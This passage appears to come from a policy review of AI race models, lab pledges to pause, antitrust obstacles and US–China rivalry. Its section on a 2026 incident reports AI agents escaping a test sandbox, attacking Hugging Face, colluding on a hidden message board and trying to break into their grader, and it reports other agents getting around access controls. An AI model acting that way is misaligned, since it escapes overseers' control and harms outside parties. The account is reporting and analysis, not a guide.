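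In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that could see one another's capabilities often took greater risks. They chose their safety levels once and could not respond to one another afterwards. Visibility is more useful when each side can slow down, watch what the other does, and speed up again if necessary.

### Three labs and a prize for arriving first

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster AI companies go when they compete than they would under a common rule. In his model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They keep to that share throughout a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out all three.

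Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI reaches each new level, but it also means living with dangerous systems for longer. In Gan's main case, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, because a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by about 64%.

Gan presents the inputs as assumptions for a scenario, not as estimates. He takes several from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, including that there are three companies and that a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the competition so that they would choose that share.

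Finishing a month earlier is worth about 0.25% of a lab's stake because its profits start sooner, and another 2.5% because it improves the lab's odds of winning a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's value. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

The extra speed also endangers the other two labs, but each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total. It therefore needs three times as much safety in return for a month's delay. The value of a month is the fall in cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) when all three labs take a month longer. Each lab will accept the delay only if this value is at least 3 × 2.75% = 8.25%. Under a common rule, the labs count the danger to all three and none can gain a lead, so they accept a month's delay if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%.

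| What makes the labs hurry | Lowest acceptable value of a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prize and the danger they ignore | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize alone | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| The danger they ignore alone | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

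The share of the risk due to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the original risk and the risk under the common rule. If the labs first start counting all the danger from their own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes only the last 39% of the gap. The average of these two shares is about 65%. The order matters because ignoring two-thirds of the danger triples the effect of every reason to hurry, including the prize.

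These percentages are weak evidence about real companies. Gan chose the value of a lead, rather than measuring it, so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed, and he acknowledges that this choice largely determines how much of their hurry the prize explains. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average share explained by the prize falls from 65% to 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, his labs would go faster than he assumed even without a prize. He cites surveys in which AI researchers typically put the risk at 5–10%, although they weren't asked about a takeoff at full speed.

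The 69-month takeoff also depends on computing power doubling every six months, which would multiply it about 2,900 times over that period. Without that growth, 0.06% of computing power would achieve little. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the labs' best common choice would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. But racing remains much more dangerous than a common rule in nearly all the variations Gan tries, so the direction of his result is more believable than the exact numbers.

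Adding labs makes the race more dangerous. With two labs, each devotes 11% of its computing power to capability research, and the risk of disaster is 53%. With four or five, each devotes 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%. Each extra lab gives the others one more rival to beat and reduces the share of the danger that each lab takes into account. These figures assume that adding labs would not increase the danger if every lab kept the same speed. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the calculated cases, which range from one lab to five.

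### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then makes one lab slow down and lets the other two choose their best response. The last column of the table compares the resulting fall in risk with the fall that would come from holding all three labs to the same level.

| Research share of the lab that slows down | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows down | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's benefit |
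| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One lab's restraint reduces the danger somewhat, but most of it remains. The lab's rivals also slow down a little, because with one competitor nearly out of the race, each has a better chance of winning the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize were smaller compared with the rest of a lab's value, however, slight restraint by one lab would make the others speed up.

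Under Gan's formula, a lab that cuts its research to 0.06% finishes about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 25% to 43%.

Under the common rule, each of the three labs has more than three times the expected payoff that it gets from racing. But if one lab went back to 50% while the other two kept to the rule, it would raise its own payoff by about 40% and the chance of catastrophe from 6% to about 40%. A voluntary promise by all three would therefore fail in this model, for the same reason as in a prisoner's dilemma.

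Publishing all capability findings immediately would work better, because the three labs would advance together and none could get ahead. A lab that sped up would share the benefit of earlier arrival with the other two, just as it already exposes them to the danger. It would then weigh the benefit against the danger as a common rule does, so all three labs would voluntarily slow to the pace that rule would set. Gan points out that real publication comes with delays, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use the findings. The last problem is serious because his model includes nobody outside the three labs who might use their findings to race.

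Safety requirements reduce risk less when capability research has no speed limit, because labs respond by speeding up. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on capability research, the risk would be 4%. Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. A 25% productivity gain would reduce the risk to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once the labs speed up.

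The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 calls for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race. He did not model how well the audits would work.

### When greater danger changes nothing

In both of these models, a higher hazard gives racers more reason to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a higher hazard need not have this effect. In its model, two rivals are close to building AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it or let the other go first. A disaster hurts both equally, whoever causes it.

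Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the side that deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs 10, and there is an 80% chance that it is safe. The side that deploys first can expect 80 − 10 = 70, minus a fifth of the loss from a disaster. The other side gains nothing and can expect the same fifth of the loss.

| Each side's loss in a disaster | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | Advantage of deploying first |
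| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

The possible disaster lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". When the loss is 1,000, each side would be better off if nobody deployed AGI, but each still prefers deploying first to being beaten. He calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it includes any prize between 12.5 and 262.5. If the loss is 10,000, the upper end rises to about 2,500.

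Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In his simple model of a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't attack avoids the war, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In his AGI race, waiting protects nobody, because the rival goes ahead with the same chance of disaster. His AGI race is the two-country race in the extreme case where a second racer adds no danger.

The algebra is right, but the result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If a side thinks its rival might wait too, and both get 0 if neither deploys, waiting can be the better choice. With a possible loss of 1,000, it is better if the rival's chance of deploying is below 65%, and a possible loss of 10,000 raises that threshold to 96.5%. Greater danger therefore encourages restraint when both sides might wait. Tan cites a RAND model in which enough danger makes mutual restraint stable, but he thinks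 it describes rivals who haven't yet started to race.

The two sides must also be equally careful. If one developer thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, its advantage from deploying first rises from 70 to 170 when the possible loss is 1,000, and to 1,070 when the loss is 10,000. Such a developer becomes more eager to win the more it fears a disaster, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". But if it thinks its rival's AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and the loss is 1,000, it does better by 30 to let the rival go first.

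Tan also doubts that a smaller disaster would be a useful warning. It might persuade both sides that the potential loss is larger than they had thought, but in his model this wouldn't change what they do. If each side believed it was the safer developer, both would race harder. A warning would help only if it led governments to change what the winner gains or risks.

Tan proposes two such changes. In the first, a developer could put up a large deposit before deploying AGI and lose it by deploying without a safety certificate. To make a developer as cautious as someone who counted both sides' losses, the deposit would have to be twice one side's loss from a disaster. In the example that is 2,000, or 20 times the value of the prize, and Tan accepts that nobody could post enough to cover a global catastrophe. In his formula, the developer also loses the deposit only if its AGI turns out to be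 unsafe, while under his proposal it would lose the deposit for any uncertified deployment, so the formula is a poor guide to how large the deposit should be.

The alternative is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the loser would need about 49% of it to remove the incentive to rush. The two sides would have to agree on this in advance, and the winner would have to hand over nearly half of a prize that might have made it far more powerful than its rival. Verification could help while both sides are still far from AGI, but Tan warns that near the end, a side that sees its rival about to win may rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

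### Why the models disagree

The three papers make different assumptions about what rivals can do and what a lead is worth.

| | Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*) | Gan | Tan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the rivals choose | Their speed at every moment | One research share for the whole takeoff | Whether to deploy first |
| Whose work creates the danger | The more capable firm's | Every lab's | The first to deploy |
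| What a lead brings | Higher profits while it lasts | Better odds of winning a prize | Nearly everything |
| What happens if one side holds back | The other may do the same | The others usually slow a little | The other goes ahead |
| Effect of greater danger | Makes pacing easier | Gives labs more reason to slow down | None if both sides are equally careful |

The labs in Gan's model can't slow down for a few months to see whether the others follow, so he may be too pessimistic about restraint by one company. Fudenberg and Koh allow this, but their model has only two firms, and both agree on where the safety limit is and how dangerous it is to pass it. Real companies disagree about both. They might promise to stay below the limit and still pass it, as participants did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment when the threshold was uncertain. Tan's model is most relevant when one side is about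 to finish and the other has no way to stop it.

The papers also differ on whether the companies would want a speed limit. Gan's labs earn nothing from the takeoff until it is over and discount the future by only about 3% a year, so as a group they would willingly spend nearly six years on it if that made them safer. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* earn more with every step forward, and if the effective hazard is low enough, both prefer to race until disaster strikes. Gan's labs would welcome an enforceable speed limit, but a government would have to impose one on firms that prefer to race.

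None of these calculations includes the lives of people outside the race. Counting them could end the two-country race, but it would make no difference in Tan's model with equally careful rivals, because letting the rival go first leaves the risk unchanged. A company that cared about those people would have a reason to hold back if it had evidence that the rival might wait, or that a few more months would make the technology safer.

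## AI companies' promises to hold back, 2023–2026

In most of the race models, a company that slows down alone risks losing its lead. Even so, AI companies have been promising since 2018 to hold back in certain circumstances, and in 2026 two of them stopped some of their most valuable work.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked why companies might put too little into safety even if all of them would rather be careful. All three were then affiliated with OpenAI. Like AI companies, drug companies profit from reaching the market early, but regulators, courts and customers punish them for unsafe products. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker for AI because customers, and often developers, can't tell how safe a neural network is, and because much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product.

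Courts also can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion.

Askell and colleagues concede that companies that arrive late sometimes do better than the first, in which case there is less reason to rush. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this and warn that assuming it could help make it true.

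They list five factors that make cooperation more likely. In the two-country trust game with risks of 15% and 20%, holding back was the better choice for a country only if it was more than 35% sure that its rival would hold back too. The table changes one payoff at a time.

| Factor | Change to the example | Confidence in the rival needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | None, but each side is already confident | 35% |
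| Large shared gains from cooperating | Mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 0 | 27% |
| Little to lose by cooperating alone | Holding back alone costs 22 instead of 23.5 | 24% |
| Little to gain by defecting alone | Racing alone costs 10 instead of 6.5 | 26% |
| Large shared losses if nobody cooperates | Mutual racing costs 22 instead of 20 | 19% |

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarises the advice in a paper by Askell and colleagues as communicating risks and benefits, working together on technical problems, being more open, and rewarding companies that meet standards. None of this required companies to slow down. Askell and colleagues wrote that companies could cooperate on safety and still compete in research. By 2026 the companies were discussing limits on research, which are much harder for competitors to agree on.

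### Promises and their escape clauses

OpenAI's 2018 charter includes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter suggests that this might apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. If companies kept such promises, they would work on a single project during the last and most dangerous stage of development. But companies are rarely the best judges of their competitors' merits, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify.

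In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies wouldn't. No leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

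Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, still thinks the letter made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a reasonable objection to stopping early, but it doesn't explain who would stop later, when the models would be more useful and more profitable.

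At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Each company sets its own limits and judges whether a model has reached them, much as each country writes its own pledge under the Paris Agreement.

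Several companies' policies also let them weaken their safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to create a serious danger, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small. If it lowered them, it would also press the American government to regulate.

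The same reasoning keeps both countries racing when a second racer adds little danger, but it is weaker when several companies use it. Suppose the first careless release creates a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each later one adds two percentage points. Four companies that follow the first can each say truthfully that their own release adds little risk, but together they raise it from 10% to 18%.

The clauses could also do some good, because a company that wants its rivals to stay careful has a reason not to be the first to stop being careful itself. Doing so would release them from their promises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sustain pacing with a threat of this kind. But the threat deters only a company that fears its rivals' carelessness more than it wants to get ahead.

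Anthropic had made the firmest promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment and no longer promised to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors carried on. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found the change understandable but worried that without fixed limits the danger could grow gradually without ever causing alarm.

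Kaplan's argument is right if the other companies would carry on and one company's pause would hardly slow them. But it also means that the promise no longer requires a company to stop in a close race, when stopping would matter most. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals who can see one another's capabilities take the greatest risks when they are close together.

A more useful kind of condition depends on what rivals do rather than how far behind they are. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". In a trust game, a believable statement like this can be enough to start cooperation if both sides make one and each can check what the other does.

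### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks without supervision, escaped the closed environment they were supposed to work in. Hundreds of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system grading them.

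Nobody was hurt, and Amodei described the economic damage as minimal. He was more worried that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a guess about future models, but it doesn't depend on OpenAI having been unusually careless, since Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

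The incident was the kind of smaller disaster that might make companies more careful before a larger one happens. Tan doubted that such a warning would change what equally careful rivals do, but in the short run this one led OpenAI to stop part of its training and Amodei to begin arguing publicly for a slower pace. Still, a company can respond to a warning by repairing its own systems and then going just as fast.

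Senior employees of several leading laboratories had also signed a statement in July describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research. They were saying that their companies faced a coordination failure they could not solve on their own.

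### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. One reason he gave was the Hugging Face incident. Another was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement. He proposed a three-step plan to pace development rather than halt it, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

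| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's, check that it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents | Each company alone |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | The companies, probably with help from governments |
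| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Governments |

Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, admitting inspectors. This is the least restrictive of the three steps, since a company can admit inspectors and still race. But the other two depend on it, because a rival that can't see inside Anthropic can't tell whether Anthropic has slowed down. Bank supervisors already work this way, with desks inside the banks they oversee.

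Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, whose AI company was by then called SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the general idea. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. His position is consistent if each company suffers most from its own mistakes, but it is less convincing for a danger that every company's product would impose on everyone.

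On 29 September six companies, including Meta, signed an accord at the White House. They promised to strengthen their internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up board committees on safety. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the accord because it encouraged steps similar to his first one, though it did nothing to bring about his second.

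By late November Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and METR's researchers had reviewed its internal data and interviewed its staff. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. He still thinks this partial access is worthwhile. Evaluators may be able to catch a large secret training run with it, but would find it harder to notice that a company had discovered a faster way to train.

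### What the pauses cost

A pause tells rivals more about a company's intentions if it gives up something valuable. These are the main ones of 2026.

| Company and month | What it stopped | Effect on its position in the race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Probably small |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training, for several weeks | Unclear, probably small |
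| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and an October release | Probably significant |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model, for at least six weeks | Significant, according to Amodei |

In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. It began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so it doesn't seem to have lost much time. Any company that had just lost control of hundreds of agents would have had its own reasons to stop and repair its systems, whatever its rivals were doing.

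OpenAI went further in September, when it paused work on an agent that had got around controls on its internet access during training. The company said it would resume only once it was confident that it had better safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Delaying a flagship model gives competitors time to win customers, but a model that exceeds its limits is also a poor product, so the delay was partly in OpenAI's own commercial interest.

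Anthropic's November delay is the clearest case of restraint, because Amodei says it didn't follow any incident. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its latest model (the long first stage of building it) from November to January. The company would use the time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) from theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

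*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause very substantial. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the pause would use up about half of a three-month lead. In Gan's model, it would lower a lab's odds of beating each rival by about 10%. The pause may set Anthropic back less than this, since it can keep improving and selling its existing models and prepare the next one while it waits.

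At the same time, Anthropic also moved more than 100 people from work on capabilities to alignment and safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It is also testing a rule that nobody may use a new model to research the next one's capabilities until 14 days after training ends.

These measures slow a company that has been speeding up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that lost six weeks of the year would still make as much progress in the other 46 as it once made in 92. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise could have had many causes, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected restraint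 to ruin the company.

No rival is known to have slowed down because OpenAI or Anthropic did. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that on 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with each company proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis supported a call for a global agreement the same day. Neither statement, as Axios describes it, included a matching delay. Two days is too short to expect one, but rivals had had months to respond to OpenAI's pauses.

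Companies seem to copy one another's less burdensome safety measures, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is one example. But while the staff and customers a practice attracts can make up for the burden of adopting it, a company that copies a six-week delay loses six weeks. Amodei also admits that leading by example works best for a company at the front of the race, and that such a company speeds up the whole field. Thezvi thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because even Anthropic's standards are far too low for what it is building.

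### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

AI companies that don't want to slow down alone could agree to do it together. In the United States, that could break the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

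If AI companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, customers might pay the same prices for worse models than competition would have given them, much as buyers pay more for steel when steelmakers agree to make less of it. The law firm Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument could justify such an agreement if a court saw it as nothing more than a limit on output. The firm thinks companies would face less legal risk if they paid for safety research together and each set its own timetable, but that arrangement wouldn't slow any of them down.

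In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The judges said that making exceptions for potentially dangerous products would amount to repealing antitrust law. Even under the rule of reason, they looked for benefits to competition, and a lower risk of human extinction is not obviously such a benefit.

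As Askell and colleagues point out, a price war is also a coordination failure for the companies in it, but their customers gain, and antitrust law exists partly to keep companies competing on price. A race to the bottom on safety can harm people who aren't customers, which economists would call an externality. A court that looks only at what subscribers get for their money will miss most of that harm.

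On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying users across the country. According to Huamani, they treat the executives' public replies to Amodei as the core of an illegal agreement, and the employees' July statement as an early sign of it. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

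Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the plaintiffs' charge that the companies are replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, the race makes individual accountability very hard to sustain. But the plaintiffs have a point about trust, since competitors can easily bend an agreement they write for themselves.

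Antitrust plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, because rivals may lawfully behave alike if each decides alone. But in a trust game, each side needs to hear the other say that it will slow down if its rival does, and a lawyer may read such an exchange as an offer and an acceptance. Executives who want to stay out of court therefore have a reason not to give each other the assurance they need.

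The sums could be large, because a successful plaintiff in an American antitrust case can collect three times the damage. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5% less. The damage would be $600 million a year, and the companies could owe $1.8 billion for each year.

SpaceXAI tried to separate its case from the other companies' and take it to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies agreed to anything, or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

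### For and against an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government could mediate the talks or waive the antitrust rules. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. As the headline suggests, the Trump administration suspects them of trying to keep competitors out.

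Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust policy should allow joint safety work without giving up its basic principles. He worries that companies may avoid even clearly beneficial cooperation for fear of an investigation. A similar argument appears in Lawfare, with a coordinated pause as the hardest example.

Others think the companies already have enough room to coordinate under antitrust law. Miller, a practising lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures offer different degrees of protection and oversight. One American law, for instance, limits the damages that registered joint research ventures may have to pay, though Holland & Knight think it would only partly protect a pacing agreement. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to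 start giving the public more confidence in its safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Lawyers were still debating the issue in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a safety slowdown needs special protection.

Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different kinds of cooperation. The companies can probably share test results, report incidents and give evaluators access now, since none of this restricts output. Agreeing on a maximum speed would restrict output and so carries a real legal risk. A temporary exemption could cover only that subject, with officials present to make sure that nobody discusses prices.

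An exemption would make an agreement legal, but it wouldn't make the companies keep it. Each would have the same temptation to cheat as a member of an oil cartel, who gains by pumping more while the others hold back. Embedded evaluators might expose cheating, but someone would still have to penalize it.

### From promises to legislation

In his November essay, Amodei wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A law also avoids most of the antitrust problem, because competitors may generally lobby for one together and obeying it isn't a conspiracy. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and to let regulators block a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

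He also proposes that companies wait 60–90 days before they use a new model to develop the next. If each generation takes 90 days to build, a 60-day wait would cut the number of generations per year from about four to between two and three. If AI systems could build one in ten days, the same wait would cut the number from about 36 to five. The rule would therefore slow the runaway progress he fears more than it would slow ordinary development.

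David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't. A $20 million audit equals 0.03% of annual sales for a company that sells $60 billion a year, but twice the annual sales of one that sells $10 million. His objection is strong against rules for every model, but much weaker against rules for only the most capable ones, which cost far more than $20 million to build. Axios adds that small models that anyone can download and alter are also dangerous, so exempting all of them also carries risk.

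Others distrust those calling for restraint. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but he doesn't want Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the race, to set the pace. A shared limit on the pace of development would tend to keep companies in their current order, which benefits whoever is ahead. Chinese state media made the same complaint about American companies as a group.

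This gives governments a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but the danger could still be real, since a company can profit from a true warning. A company that delays its own next model by six weeks gives some evidence that it believes its warning, because one that wanted only to hinder its rivals would have no reason to delay unless it expected to win favourable rules worth more than the lost time. Axios reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this, saying that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule.

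The United States had passed no new law on the subject by early December. Trump has dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as "a HOAX" but has also shown some openness to further safeguards. The Democrats won control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. To pass a law, they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

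On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models until safety measures catch up. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company are also defending themselves against other plaintiffs, who allege that they agreed to slow down. An order against all five would keep any of them from losing ground to the others, but it would not bind their competitors in China.

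## The United States, China and superintelligence

American law can slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so opponents of a slowdown often describe the race as one between the two countries, with artificial superintelligence (ASI) as the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines ASI as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Nobody has built ASI or is certain that it can be built.

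Proposals for handling the rivalry between the United States and China differ mainly in what they predict will happen if one country gets ahead. The leader might use its lead to make superintelligence safe, or it might bring on a war or a disaster. Its rival might also sabotage the work before it is finished. Supporters of a treaty want to keep either country from pursuing such a lead.

### Win first, then slow down

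Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to speed up AI research so much that a lead of months could become an overwhelming military advantage. If China won, he argued, its government could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. He also thought a large American lead would make the technology safer, because a country two years ahead can stop for six months to check its systems and still finish first, while one only two months ahead has to rush through the most dangerous stage. The United States could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

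The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, because the further ahead a leader is in that model, the more precautions it can take without losing the race.

American officials add that slowing down would be dangerous even before anyone builds ASI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that hackers are using Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to ASI, backed by more than $53 billion. If the United States alone stopped, China would have time to catch up.

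Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the plan would work. China would have to stand by while the United States built ASI, and then either accept American terms or lose a war with losses Americans could bear. An American monopoly on ASI could also help a dictator at home. The plan also requires the American government to use its lead to work on safety. A government that has treated every month as vital may find it hard to give up six months, and the Trump administration has given little sign of wanting to.

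### Why the race might defeat itself

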